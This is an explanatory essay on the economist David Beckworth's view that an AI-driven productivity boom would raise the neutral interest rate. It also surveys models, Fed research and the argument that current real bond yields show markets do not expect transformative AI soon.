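# David Beckworth on an AI productivity boom, the neutral interest rate and Federal Reserve policy

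## Who Beckworth is and what the neutral rate means

David Beckworth is a monetary economist at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, and hosts the weekly podcast *Macro Musings*. He holds that rapid productivity growth from artificial intelligence would raise the neutral interest rate, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. He also accepts that interest rates today are too low to suggest that investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. Both views matter for policy at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which steers a short-term interest rate and has to judge where the neutral rate is to know whether its own rate is stimulating or restraining the economy. If AI raises the neutral rate and the Fed leaves its own rate unchanged, policy becomes looser even if the Fed didn't intend it to.

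### Beckworth's background

Beckworth took his doctorate at the University of Georgia and worked as an international economist at the US Treasury. His Simon & Schuster author page, *David Beckworth*, also lists assistant professorships at Texas State and Western Kentucky universities. He told the economist Jon Hartley in a Hoover Institution interview (2025) that the blog he started after the 2008 financial crisis led to op-eds, books and eventually the job at Mercatus. He now directs the center's monetary policy program, and his Mercatus Center staff page, *David Beckworth*, lists his main subjects as the Fed's targets, tools, operating system and governance. He has run the podcast since 2016 and interviewed hundreds of people on it, including Nobel laureates and presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks.

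Beckworth argues for nominal GDP targeting, in which a central bank keeps total dollar spending growing along a steady path and lets inflation vary with supply. Most central banks today target inflation instead. He got the idea from George Selgin, a monetary economist then at the University of Georgia, who calls Beckworth his "former student". Beckworth told the Hoover Institution that Selgin was then proposing it as a way to handle big positive productivity shocks, such as the surge of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Other economists took it up after 2008 to address nearly the opposite problem, a collapse in spending. Beckworth therefore learned to think about how central banks should respond to productivity jumps long before the debate about AI.

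### Nominal, real and neutral rates

The interest rate on a loan contract is a nominal rate, which means it is measured in dollars. A lender who earns 4% over a year in which prices rise by 2.5% can buy only about 1.5% more at the end. Economists therefore work with the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. They use expected inflation because borrowers and lenders must decide before they know how prices will change.

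The Fed sets policy by steering the federal funds rate, the overnight rate at which banks lend to one another. Suppose it holds that rate at 4% and people expect inflation of 2.5%. The real policy rate is then 1.5%, and whether that is loose or tight depends on the neutral rate. If the neutral rate is 2%, the real rate is half a point below it. Borrowing is cheap relative to what new investment earns, so spending picks up and inflation tends to follow. If the neutral rate is 1%, the same real rate is half a point above it and holds the economy back. A rise in the neutral rate from 1% to 2% would therefore turn a tight policy into a loose one even if the federal funds rate stayed at 4%.

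Economists also call the neutral rate the natural rate, or r-star. The idea goes back to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In *The productivity gap*, Selgin, Beckworth and Bahadir (2015) describe a neutral policy as one that minimizes the Fed's contribution to booms and busts. On a Brookings podcast, Lukasz Rachel, an economist at University College London, gave a longer-run definition of r-star as the level toward which interest rates converge once today's shocks have passed, in an economy with full employment and inflation on target.

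These definitions can give different answers in the same year. Selgin and his coauthors define a neutral rate that rises and falls with the productivity growth people currently expect, whereas Rachel's anchor moves slowly. A burst of AI-driven growth that everyone expected to fade after three years could raise the neutral rate in Selgin and Beckworth's sense but leave Rachel's anchor nearly unchanged. The shorter-run version matters more to a central bank setting rates next month, but it is harder to determine.

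### Estimates of a rate that nobody can observe

The neutral rate is the hypothetical interest rate that would keep the economy in balance. No market quotes it, so economists can't look it up as they can the federal funds rate. Selgin and colleagues call it "neither observable nor readily estimated" and say the Fed instead responds to inflation and unemployment, which give at best a rough indication of how tight or loose policy is. Economists mostly infer the neutral rate from how the economy has performed. If output runs above its sustainable level while the real rate is 1.5%, they conclude that the neutral rate was higher than 1.5%. That evidence comes late, and statistical agencies may revise it.

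Economists can therefore look at the same interest rates and disagree about policy. Beckworth (2015), in a post on his old blog, described one such dispute, about the US housing boom of the 2000s. John Taylor, the Stanford economist, thought the Fed had pushed rates below their natural level. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, thought the natural level had itself fallen and the Fed had merely followed it down.

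Research by Rachel, summarized by Brookings, puts the real natural rate on safe assets such as government debt at around 0% to 1.2% in advanced economies, down from above 7% in the early 1980s. The research appeared in the fall 2025 *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, and Rachel (2026) later presented it in *What next for r* at a Bank of England conference on transformative AI. The range is mostly below what financial markets expect. If the range is right, the 1.5% real rate in the example would be restrictive by 0.3 to 1.5 points, which is a wide spread for a central bank choosing between quarter-point moves.

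Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many estimates of the U.S. neutral rate have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. The popular explanations are rising government debt and the prospect of faster productivity growth from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch tested both with an event study, which measures how bond yields move in a short window around a piece of news. They found that neither fiscal news nor AI news accounts for the increase. This is evidence against the idea that AI has already raised the neutral rate, but it doesn't settle Beckworth's claim, which is about the effect of an actual productivity boom.

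*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a 2026 St. Louis Fed speech, notes that many observers expect productivity to keep growing at a high rate, which could ease inflation pressures and allow the Fed to lower its policy rate. If the same growth raises the neutral rate, as Beckworth holds, a rate cut would loosen policy by more than the size of the cut. Yung's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* reports that in February 2026 Fed officials were treating a possible AI productivity surge as a reason for patience on rate cuts. They had in mind the information-technology boom of the 1990s, which raised the economy's long-run potential but complicated policy decisions at the time.

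### A productivity boom is not transformative AI

Two measures of productivity come up in this debate. Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and economists use it to measure technical progress. A firm that buys each employee a second machine will probably raise its output per hour, but its TFP rises only if output grows faster than the combined input of labor and capital. In the standard accounting, growth in labor productivity equals TFP growth plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour. With a capital share of one third, capital per hour growing at 3% a year adds one percentage point to annual labor productivity growth, even without technical progress.

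The difference matters for AI because so much of the present boom is investment. The Chicago Fed calculates that US labor productivity grew an average of 1.1% a year from 2011 to 2019 and 2.5% a year from 2023 to 2026. The St. Louis Fed speaker credited much of the recovery to firms' spending on automation, including AI, but was less sure how AI is affecting productivity growth across the whole economy.

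Economists would ordinarily call an acceleration of 1.4 points a productivity boom. The United States had one from the mid-1990s to 2004, interrupted by the dot-com crash. Fed officials are considering gains on this scale too. In a March 2026 speech published by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), the most favorable of several AI scenarios had long-run productivity growth "noticeably higher" than 2.25% a year. The speaker did not claim to know which scenario was most likely and thought it would probably take years to tell.

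Transformative AI is a different case, in which AI speeds up economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year. The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia and his coauthors, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, use the term this way. When Halperin explained it to Beckworth in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he compared it to the change from the world before the Industrial Revolution to the world after it. Compounding the growth rates shows roughly how far apart the cases are.

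| Case | Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labor productivity, 2011–19 | 1.1% | 63 | 1.1 |
| US labor productivity, 2023–26 | 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 |
| GDP growth that Halperin would call "astounding" | 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| GDP growth under transformative AI | 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The upper rows measure output per hour and the lower rows measure total output, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that the difference in measures hardly matters.

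Halperin argues that if markets expected 30% growth within the next few decades, long-term real interest rates would be far above today's levels. But a boom like that of the late 1990s would move rates by an amount that many other things could also cause, so rates are nearly useless for telling whether markets expect one. He told Beckworth that even 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. He also said a repeat of the dot-com years was entirely plausible, with AI companies earning a great deal and growth rising but staying well below 30%.

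Beckworth is not always careful about this distinction. Just before Halperin made that point about 5%, Beckworth had said that real rates were not yet high enough to suggest "robust, rapid growth". Halperin agreed, then narrowed the claim, saying that interest rates came close to ruling out the extreme scenario on a short horizon. Growth a percentage point or so faster than before is still compatible with the rates Beckworth was describing, and the Fed is more likely to face that kind of growth in the next few years.

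### Where Beckworth has spoken on the subject

Beckworth's statements are spread over more than a decade, and the earliest concern a productivity surge unrelated to modern AI.

- March 2015: *The productivity gap*, with Selgin and Berrak Bahadir, appeared in the *Journal of Policy Modeling*. The authors derive the neutral rate from a growth model in which faster productivity growth raises it, and fault the Fed for its response to the surge after 2001. Beckworth took up the argument on his blog the following month.
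- May 2024: Beckworth interviewed Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, at a live recording on May 9 that the San Francisco Fed's *Mary C. Daly at the Mercatus Center* (2024) records. The show notes from Macro Musings list the path of r-star and the long-term effects of AI as separate topics.
- December 2024: Zachary Mazlish, then an economist at Oxford, came on the podcast. About eighteen minutes of the episode went to transformative AI, going by the timestamps from Macro Musings (2024), including its effect on asset prices and the best monetary policy in a world of high growth.
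- September 2025: on his Substack newsletter, *Macroeconomic Policy Nexus*, Beckworth published "The Fed's Hidden Powers and Its AI Future". Its subtitle promises a hidden legal power of the Fed, a glimpse of a rate-setting committee run by AI, and the prospect of "productivity-driven deflation", meaning a fall in prices that comes from cheaper production.
- March 2026: Beckworth recorded the interview with Halperin on March 31. It holds his most direct statements on AI and real interest rates.

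Beckworth seems not to have written a separate essay on AI and the neutral rate. Judging by the titles on his Substack, the September 2025 post comes closest, but its subtitle is about prices and institutions. *Kevin Warsh and the Future of the Fed* (Beckworth 2026), a later post, lists twelve highlights from a conversation about the new Fed chair, none of them about AI or the neutral rate. The interviews are therefore the main record of his views on AI and interest rates, and the 2015 paper is the only place where he and his coauthors worked out the underlying theory in full.

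An interview is awkward evidence of a host's opinions, since a good host spends much of it restating the guest's. When Beckworth said "we're not there yet" in the Mercatus Center conversation, he was summarizing the conclusion of Halperin's paper and asking Halperin whether he had it right. He spoke more clearly for himself on the link between growth and interest rates. He brought up the return on capital alongside Halperin's argument about saving, and described firms borrowing heavily to invest because they foresee high profits. He then combined the two arguments: "Rapid growth from rapid productivity gains is going to make rates go higher."

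## Why faster expected productivity growth should raise the neutral rate

Beckworth told Halperin that rapid productivity gains push rates up, an argument he had made more fully in a paper eleven years earlier. In that paper, Selgin and colleagues use a textbook growth model in which a household decides each year how much to consume and save, competitive firms produce with capital and labor, and technology improves at a steady rate.

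The argument starts from the premise that people would rather have a steady standard of living than a lean year followed by a rich one. When productivity is growing they will be richer later whether or not they save, so they would like to bring some of that spending forward. The economy as a whole can't do this, because next year's output doesn't exist yet. The real interest rate therefore has to be high enough to make households content to wait. Firms can pay it because the return on capital settles at the same level. Selgin and colleagues solve for the rate at which all of this is consistent:

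r = −ln(β) + σg + n

Here r is the real neutral rate and g is the growth rate of productivity. The discount factor β is the weight a household puts on satisfaction next year relative to satisfaction now. With β at 0.99, the first term is about 1%, which is the rate an impatient household would require even without growth. The last term, n, is the growth rate of the labor force, and it appears because the household values consumption per person and gives no extra weight to years with more people. In versions of the model that do add that weight, n drops out.

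The authors call σ a risk-aversion parameter, but in this formula it measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Its inverse, 1/σ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or how readily people shift spending between now and later when the real interest rate changes. Rachel's paper for Brookings uses σ for the elasticity itself, so his σ of 0.5 corresponds to a σ of 2 in the 2015 formula.

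Suppose that impatience contributes 1 percentage point, labor-force growth contributes 0.5, and productivity growth rises from 1% to 2% a year.

| Elasticity of intertemporal substitution | σ in the 2015 formula | Neutral rate at 1% growth | Neutral rate at 2% growth | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50% | 3.50% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.93% | 4.36% | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.50% | 5.50% | 2.00 |

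The neutral rate rises most when people respond least to interest rates (a low elasticity), because they then need a large reward to put off spending, and faster growth gives them more spending to put off. The levels in the table are well above Rachel's estimate of 0% to 1.2%, because the formula leaves out retirement saving, the premium investors pay for safety and foreign demand for government bonds. I would therefore trust the formula more for changes in the rate than for its level.

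The authors measure g with TFP growth, which probably understates the long-run effect on the neutral rate. The production function as printed multiplies all output by technology, but the later steps of the published derivation work only if technology multiplies labor alone. In that case g is the long-run growth rate of output per worker. If capital's share of income is one third, an extra point of TFP growth eventually adds 1.5 points to growth in output per worker, because firms add capital as well.

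Selgin and colleagues think that, in practice, the neutral rate moves because productivity growth does. Between 1970 and 2006, US TFP growth ranged from −4.2% to 5.6%, while population growth was seldom more than 0.28 percentage points from 1%. They hold impatience constant, as in most models, though they concede that estimates of it vary wildly. In their working version, the neutral rate equals its average plus σ times the amount by which expected productivity growth exceeds its own average.

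### Saving less and borrowing more

In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin explained the link through saving. People who expect to earn much more next year have little reason to save this year, and a smaller supply of savings raises the interest rate just as a smaller supply of apples raises their price. Beckworth's point about the return on capital concerns the demand for savings, since firms that expect AI to be profitable want to borrow more at any given interest rate. Halperin agreed and mentioned a recent Meta bond issue of roughly $27 billion.

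Beckworth is right that the two channels push rates in the same direction, but their effects don't simply add up. In the 2015 model, households live forever and in the long run will supply as much saving as firms want at the rate in the formula. If firms want more capital, the capital stock grows until its return falls back to that rate. Investment demand can therefore hold rates up for some years, but it doesn't change their long-run level. Halperin alluded to this when he called the saving story "macro 101" and said that demand also matters once the supply of savings is less than perfectly elastic. In Rachel's model, people retire and die, and households will hold more wealth only if they earn a higher return, so firms' demand for capital affects the neutral rate permanently.

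Both channels are hard to see in US data so far. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports the views of two Minneapolis Fed economists, Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano. Forecasters expect the five largest investors in AI data centers to raise their capital spending from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Yet total private investment, at about $5.5 trillion, has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has shrunk. Arellano adds that the neutral rate in standard models depends on consumption growth, and that technology makes up only 7% of US consumption, compared with about 15% of output.

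McKay also doubts that many households connect a richer economy with being richer themselves, but they do respond to the stock market. The S&P 500 rose 80% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026, and McKay estimates that the extra wealth adds 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumption each year. This wealth effect is close to the saving channel, since share prices reflect expected profits and owners can spend those profits early. However, the wealthiest 10% of households hold almost 90% of the shares, so the effect is narrower than Halperin's description suggests.

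### Growth that people see coming

The neutral rate depends on the growth people still expect, because expected growth gives them a reason to borrow. A worker who expects a 10% raise next year has a reason to borrow now. If she got that raise last year and expects no further one, she can afford to spend more, but she has no reason to borrow because she expects to earn the same next year as this year.

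The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) estimates the difference using a model with households, firms, slow-moving wages and prices, and a central bank that follows a Taylor rule. The central bank sets its interest rate at the neutral rate, then adjusts it when inflation is away from target or output is away from potential. The Chicago Fed economists simulated TFP growing one percentage point faster than normal for ten years, under two assumptions about what people expect.

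In the first run, the faster growth surprises people in every period because they keep expecting it to stop. The neutral rate doesn't move. Costs and inflation fall, and the rule lowers the policy rate by about 0.75 points. In the second run, people foresee the whole decade of faster growth. Inflation falls and output rises above potential by about as much as in the first run, but the policy rate goes up by about 0.5 points. Since inflation and output behave so similarly in the two runs, the difference of roughly 1.25 points in the policy rate must be close to the rise in the neutral rate. That rise is in line with the worked example above, and it comes from saving alone because the model contains no capital.

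Actual expectations are presumably somewhere between the two runs. Linear interpolation between them implies that the policy rate would not change if people foresaw about 60% of the extra growth. The neutral rate would still have risen by about three quarters of a percentage point, but lower inflation would offset the effect on the policy rate, so anyone watching only that rate would miss the rise.

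The economists also simulated a central bank that ignores the change in the neutral rate and waits for inflation or overheating to appear. When the faster growth is fully expected, inflation rises at first instead of falling, output overshoots by much more, and the bank eventually raises its rate more than if it had acted at the start.

Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, objected to an earlier presentation of these results, arguing that people's spending responds only weakly to expected wealth. He suggested adding habits, which make people reluctant to change their consumption quickly, and households that live hand to mouth and can't borrow against future income. The Chicago Fed economists added both, with about a third of households living hand to mouth, and the direction of the results didn't change. It stayed the same even when they raised that share to 99%, because the households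 that can save determine the interest rate. This also partly answers McKay, since the result holds even if most families ignore AI when they plan their spending, as long as bondholders take it into account. The economists acknowledge that households with most of their wealth tied up in houses or college funds could weaken the result.

### Estimates of the effect of an AI boom

In the Brookings paper, Rachel assumes that AI raises TFP growth by 0.75 points a year for a decade and by 0.25 points a year after that. He also assumes that firms' markups over cost rise by 2 points and that labor's share of income gradually falls by up to 1.1 points. Over several years, these changes raise the neutral rate by slightly more than one percentage point, against a baseline that starts at 0.6% and drifts toward zero. Rachel presents this as an upside risk, not a forecast, and finds that several such risks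 would have to occur together to return the neutral rate to its level before the 2008 financial crisis.

His account of the past gives a rough estimate of how much the neutral rate changes with productivity growth. Productivity growth falls by 1.4 percentage points between his 1970 and 2050 steady states. Adrien Auclert, who discussed the paper at the conference, read from its charts that this slowdown accounts for 2.15 points of the decline in the neutral rate, or about 1.5 points for every point of productivity growth.

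In their own study of the United States from 1965 to 2024, Auclert and three coauthors attribute only 1.03 points to slower productivity growth. Auclert traces the difference from Rachel's number to an assumption about how pay rises over a career. In Rachel's model, faster growth makes each person's income climb more steeply, so people save less while they wait for the higher pay. In Auclert's, each generation starts work on higher pay than the last, but income rises over a career at the same pace as before, so individuals have no reason to change how much they save. AI could plausibly work either way, and Auclert considers the question open. If AI raises the pay of people already in work year after year, Rachel's number is the better guide. If it mainly benefits new entrants, the effect may be closer to half as large.

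### Owners who save, and the Citrini essay

The 2015 formula assumes one representative household, so who receives the income makes no difference. In reality, owners of capital save a larger share of their income than workers do. If AI moves income from workers to owners, total saving rises and the neutral rate falls. Rachel leaves inequality out of his model, but he cites research suggesting that rising inequality may have lowered the neutral rate by around one percentage point over thirty years, about as much as his AI scenario adds. The falling labor share in that scenario helps raise the neutral rate, because automation increases the demand for capital and the model has no separate class of rich savers whose saving would push the rate down. I think the effect of inequality on saving is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI boom would raise the neutral rate by as much as the formula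 implies.

Rachel also notes that uncertainty about AI could lead people to save more as a precaution. Horwich finds no sign of this in the United States, where the personal saving rate is near historic lows.

The historical evidence is thin as well. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the bond investor PIMCO, finds little empirical support for the idea that faster growth from AI would push the neutral rate up. Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter *The Overshoot*, points out that real rates did rise during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a level well above today's, but that is only one episode. Selgin and colleagues offer a reason why the link might be hard to see. From 1970 to 2006, the Fed typically lowered the federal funds rate after a jump in productivity, because inflation eased and unemployment edged up. Actual rates could then fall while the neutral rate rose.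 This explanation works for short-term rates over a few years, but it can't easily account for a link that is missing over several decades, because a central bank can't hold real rates away from neutral for that long without causing noticeable inflation or a slump.

The worry about income reached a much larger audience on February 22, 2026, when Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a long speculative essay about AI and the economy (Axios, *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, 2026). The essay is written as a memo dated June 30, 2028, and opens with unemployment at 10.2% (Barro, *Good Things Are Good*). In Beckworth's retelling, companies replace white-collar staff with AI, the people they lay off spend less, and firms respond to weak sales by automating further. Measured GDP keeps rising while labor income shrinks, which the essay calls "ghost GDP". Beckworth said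 that the stock market fell at about the same time, but he said only that it had "allegedly" reacted to the essay.

Smith (2026) complains that Citrini uses no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers can't tell which assumptions produce the crash. In Citrini's essay, labor's share of income falls from 56% to 46%. Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the missing ten percentage points go to owners, who spend part of the money and save the rest, and that their savings fund investment. Halperin told Beckworth much the same thing, that the income has to go somewhere.

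This is a good answer to the claim that spending power vanishes, but income equals output in a slump as well as in a boom. For the owners' savings to become investment, firms must want to invest that much, and the interest rate may have to fall a long way before they do. Albrecht points to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers as evidence that firms already want to. If their demand for investment faded while owners went on saving, the economy could avoid Citrini's collapse and still end up with a lower neutral rate, which alone would undercut Beckworth's argument.

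Beckworth's preferred response to Citrini was *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas on when automation could shrink the economy. Imas first assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and prices fall by 30%. People buy only a little more at the lower prices because they already have most of what they want. Output drops from 100 to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

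That version has no investment, so Imas adds it in a second model. To keep output at 100 after automation, firms would have to invest more than half of it, up from 15% before. The interest rate needed to bring about that much investment may be lower than the central bank can reach. If so, output falls until people want to save only as much as firms will invest, which happens at about 37 in his example. In this model automation lowers the neutral rate, the opposite of what Beckworth predicts.

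Imas also describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which falling wages leave young workers with less to save and the capital stock slowly shrinks. Growth turns negative in this model too, but because people save too little, which by ordinary supply and demand would push interest rates up. So even the pessimistic models imply different directions for the neutral rate.

Imas considers outright shrinkage unlikely because labor's share would have to fall very far and the rich would have to run out of things to want, which did not happen with earlier inventions such as air conditioning and foreign travel. He also expects political pressure to produce more social insurance or a public fund that gives everyone a stake in capital. In the Mercatus Center interview, Beckworth relied mostly on this political argument. He said that mass unemployment would cause public unrest,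 that Congress would respond, perhaps by mailing checks, and that "institutions will adapt".

This is a reasonable reply to Citrini, and transfers to people who spend most of their income would also support the neutral rate. But the reply is a prediction about politics, and it fits extreme cases best. Congress might never respond to a gradual shift of a few percentage points of national income toward owners, yet that shift could cancel much of the rise in the neutral rate that an ordinary productivity boom would bring.

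### Interest rates, growth and the public debt

Governments have a particular interest in the size of the effect. If the budget is balanced before interest payments, public debt grows relative to GDP whenever the interest rate on it is higher than the growth rate of the economy. In the 2015 model the economy grows at g + n. Subtracting that from the neutral rate leaves:

r − (g + n) = −ln(β) + (σ − 1)g

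With an elasticity of 1, σ is also 1 and the last term disappears. Interest rates then rise by as much as growth, so the gap between them stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.7, each extra percentage point of productivity growth widens the gap by 0.43 points. A government whose debt equals a year's GDP would then have to improve its budget balance before interest by 0.43% of GDP a year to hold the debt ratio steady. At Rachel's value of 0.5, which he says matches the average in an influential survey of estimates, the required improvement is 1% of GDP. Faster growth narrows the gap only if the elasticity is above 1.

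The dispute over careers also affects the gap between interest rates and growth. The gap would widen if interest rates rose by 1.5 points for each extra point of growth, which is Rachel's figure, and narrow if they rose by half as much.

Faster growth also improves the budget directly, by raising tax revenue. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut annual federal deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% within ten years. But AI could also bring higher interest costs, longer retirements, more people on income support, more defense spending, and a shift from wages toward more lightly taxed capital income, which together could offset more than half of the improvement. Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth has by far the largest effect on the deficit, so an error in the elasticity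 would distort a ten-year budget forecast less than an error in growth.

Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), are more optimistic. They calculate that a one-point increase in productivity growth raises the fundamental value of US government debt by 108%, while a one-point decrease lowers it by only 87%. Bondholders would therefore gain from greater uncertainty about AI even if expected growth stayed the same.

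Investors can demand higher rates as soon as they expect a boom, but the Treasury collects the extra tax only when the output arrives. Much of the existing debt carries fixed rates, which limits the rise in interest costs at first. If the boom never came, the government would have borrowed at the higher rates for years without the revenue to pay for them.

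## What current interest rates say about transformative AI

If expected growth raises interest rates, long-term rates should contain some information about how much growth investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, applied this idea to AI. Their title refers to artificial general intelligence and to the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know. The argument runs as follows:

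1. If people expected growth near 30% a year, or a high risk that AI would kill everyone, they would have much less reason to save.
2. Lower saving raises long-term real interest rates, and changes this large would raise them enormously.
3. Long-term real rates are not extraordinarily high.
4. So either investors don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years or so, or they are badly wrong about it.

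The three economists developed the essay into a paper the same year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Its simplest model gives the same formula for the real rate as Selgin and colleagues' 2015 paper, without the labor-force term. With impatience at 1% and an elasticity of 1, growth of 1% per person gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk has the same effect as extra impatience, because lenders who die can't benefit from being repaid. A 5% annual risk would add about 5 percentage points to the rate.

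The argument needs long-term rates because, over a year or two, tight monetary policy can produce high rates and low growth together.

### Why bonds and not shares

Real interest rates may be a better guide than share prices to expectations about AI. The prospect of either rapid growth or extinction would raise real rates, but the two would push share prices in opposite directions. An investor who thought both outcomes plausible might value shares at about the same price as one who thought neither was.

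Chow and colleagues add that the companies that build transformative AI may not keep the profits. A government could nationalize the companies, or they could have promised to give the profits away. A privately held company might also build it first, in which case a stock index could miss most of the gain.

Even without these problems, faster growth has an uncertain effect on the average share price. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If the elasticity is below 1, interest rates rise by more than growth does and the average share loses value. Bonds avoid this problem because their payments are fixed.

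### Growth and real rates in the data

Some recent research had found little sign that growth raises real interest rates. Chow and colleagues blame the fact that economists usually estimate expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected inflation over the next year at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

They instead use yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they subtract forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions and an estimate of default risk from ordinary bond yields. They then compare changes in each country's ten-year real rate with changes in forecasters' growth expectations for the same ten years.

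The average slope is 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about half a point higher. The estimates range from roughly 0.2 to 1. The average is well below the 1 to 2 points that standard values of the elasticity imply, though errors in measuring expected growth would bias it toward zero. Even at this slope, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 points. No country in the data has come near such a jump, so that number is only a rough guide.

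Growth expectations explain at most 10% of the variation in these changes in real rates. The results are also correlations, and the 2023 draft lists a test of causation, based on news about patents, as still in progress.

The paper also compares real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with the growth that followed. Higher rates came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This finding rests on few independent observations, because the periods overlap heavily and the four economies tend to move together.

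### Beckworth's questions to Halperin

In the Mercatus Center interview, Beckworth restated the conclusion as "we're not there yet" and contrasted it with the money going into AI. Halperin had just said that people in San Francisco were staking tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on another industrial revolution. Beckworth thought their beliefs must eventually clash with those of bond investors, and that either the AI investors would go bankrupt or the economy would take off. He asked Halperin where the "choke point" would be.

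Halperin didn't think interest rates and AI investment had to contradict each other, since AI companies could prosper in a repeat of the dot-com boom. A company that builds a data center needs customers who will pay for computing, and it can find them in an economy growing at 3%. Some investors have surely bet on faster growth, and they could lose money even if AI turns out to be very useful.

Halperin thinks rapid acceleration is possible in the long run if AI comes close to automating all human labor. He mentioned 20 years as a possible horizon, which is within the life of a 30-year bond. If investors were certain that 30% growth would begin in 20 years, the simple model would put today's 30-year real rate at about 11%. His view is therefore consistent with current yields only if investors think such an acceleration is unlikely or expect it later than he suggested.

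Beckworth then asked whether the model implied very high interest rates, given that physics predicts the universe's usable energy will eventually run out and everyone will die. Halperin replied that the rate would be infinite, but only on a loan lasting until then. Beckworth concluded that models with infinite horizons shouldn't be taken too literally. But Halperin's reply answers the objection. A bond's yield depends on what investors expect before the bond comes due, so a 30-year yield doesn't show whether they expect transformative AI in year 40.

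### What a real yield of 3% rules out

On March 31, 2026, the day of the interview, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. It has since gone higher. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) reports 3.02% on August 20 and about 2.95% on September 24. The ordinary 30-year yield was 5.295% on November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If expected inflation was the same as in August, the real yield was still about 3%.

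Ten-year real yields have also risen, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gives a slightly higher yield for December 6 on TIPS, the US Treasury's inflation-linked bonds. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that real rates accounted for most of the rise in ten-year nominal yields between February and September, so higher expected inflation was not the main cause.

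These yields are high by recent standards but far below 31%. However, the 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of rapid growth, and they may think it is only possible. Investors who had become vastly richer or died would get almost no benefit from a bond's repayment. A 20% chance of either outcome would therefore cut the price of a 30-year bond by at most about 20%, which would raise its annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points.

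| Chance of 30% growth or extinction within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year real yield (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 |
| 95% | 10.0 |

Although this calculation leaves out any change in how much people spend today, it shows the limits of the argument. A yield of 3% is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI is nearly certain, but it is compatible with a one-in-five chance, which most people would consider alarmingly high. In the interview, Halperin said only that markets weren't predicting such growth "with any strong degree of confidence".

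Real rates at ordinary levels are evidence against imminent transformative AI, but hardly any evidence against an ordinary productivity boom. Halperin concedes that even 5% growth would be hard to detect, and his own paper's estimates support this. At the average slope of 0.53, growth of 5% instead of 2.5% would raise the ten-year real rate by about 1.3 points. The rate has risen by that much since the end of 2022, but monetary policy, government borrowing and other forces can easily move yields that far, so yields alone can neither establish nor rule out that investors now expect 5% growth. The same is true of an extra percentage point of growth, which would add only about half a point to the rate.

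The objection that other forces are holding yields down is weaker when the claim is about transformative AI. If investors confidently expected 30% growth, those forces would have to be lowering yields by about 10 percentage points to keep them at current levels. Aging populations and foreign demand for safe bonds don't have effects that large.

The possibility that investors are wrong is harder to dismiss. Someone who expects transformative AI soon can try to profit by borrowing for 30 years at today's rates. But the profit would come when everyone was already rich, or never come because everyone had died. The main benefit of the trade is being able to spend the borrowed money now, and lenders limit how much an individual can borrow for that. Investors who spot such a mistake therefore have less reason to correct it than they would with an ordinary mispriced bond.

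Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that users of the forecasting website Metaculus have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since fall 2023. If bond investors agreed, and thought such AI would bring 30% growth, the 30-year yield could be up to 10 percentage points higher. Investors may doubt the forecast, or accept it but doubt that intelligence alone would speed up an economy that also needs factories, power lines and permits.

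### How yields react to AI news

Researchers running event studies have found that yields have tended to fall when new AI models are released. Yields should rise if good news about AI raises expected growth and higher expected growth raises interest rates.

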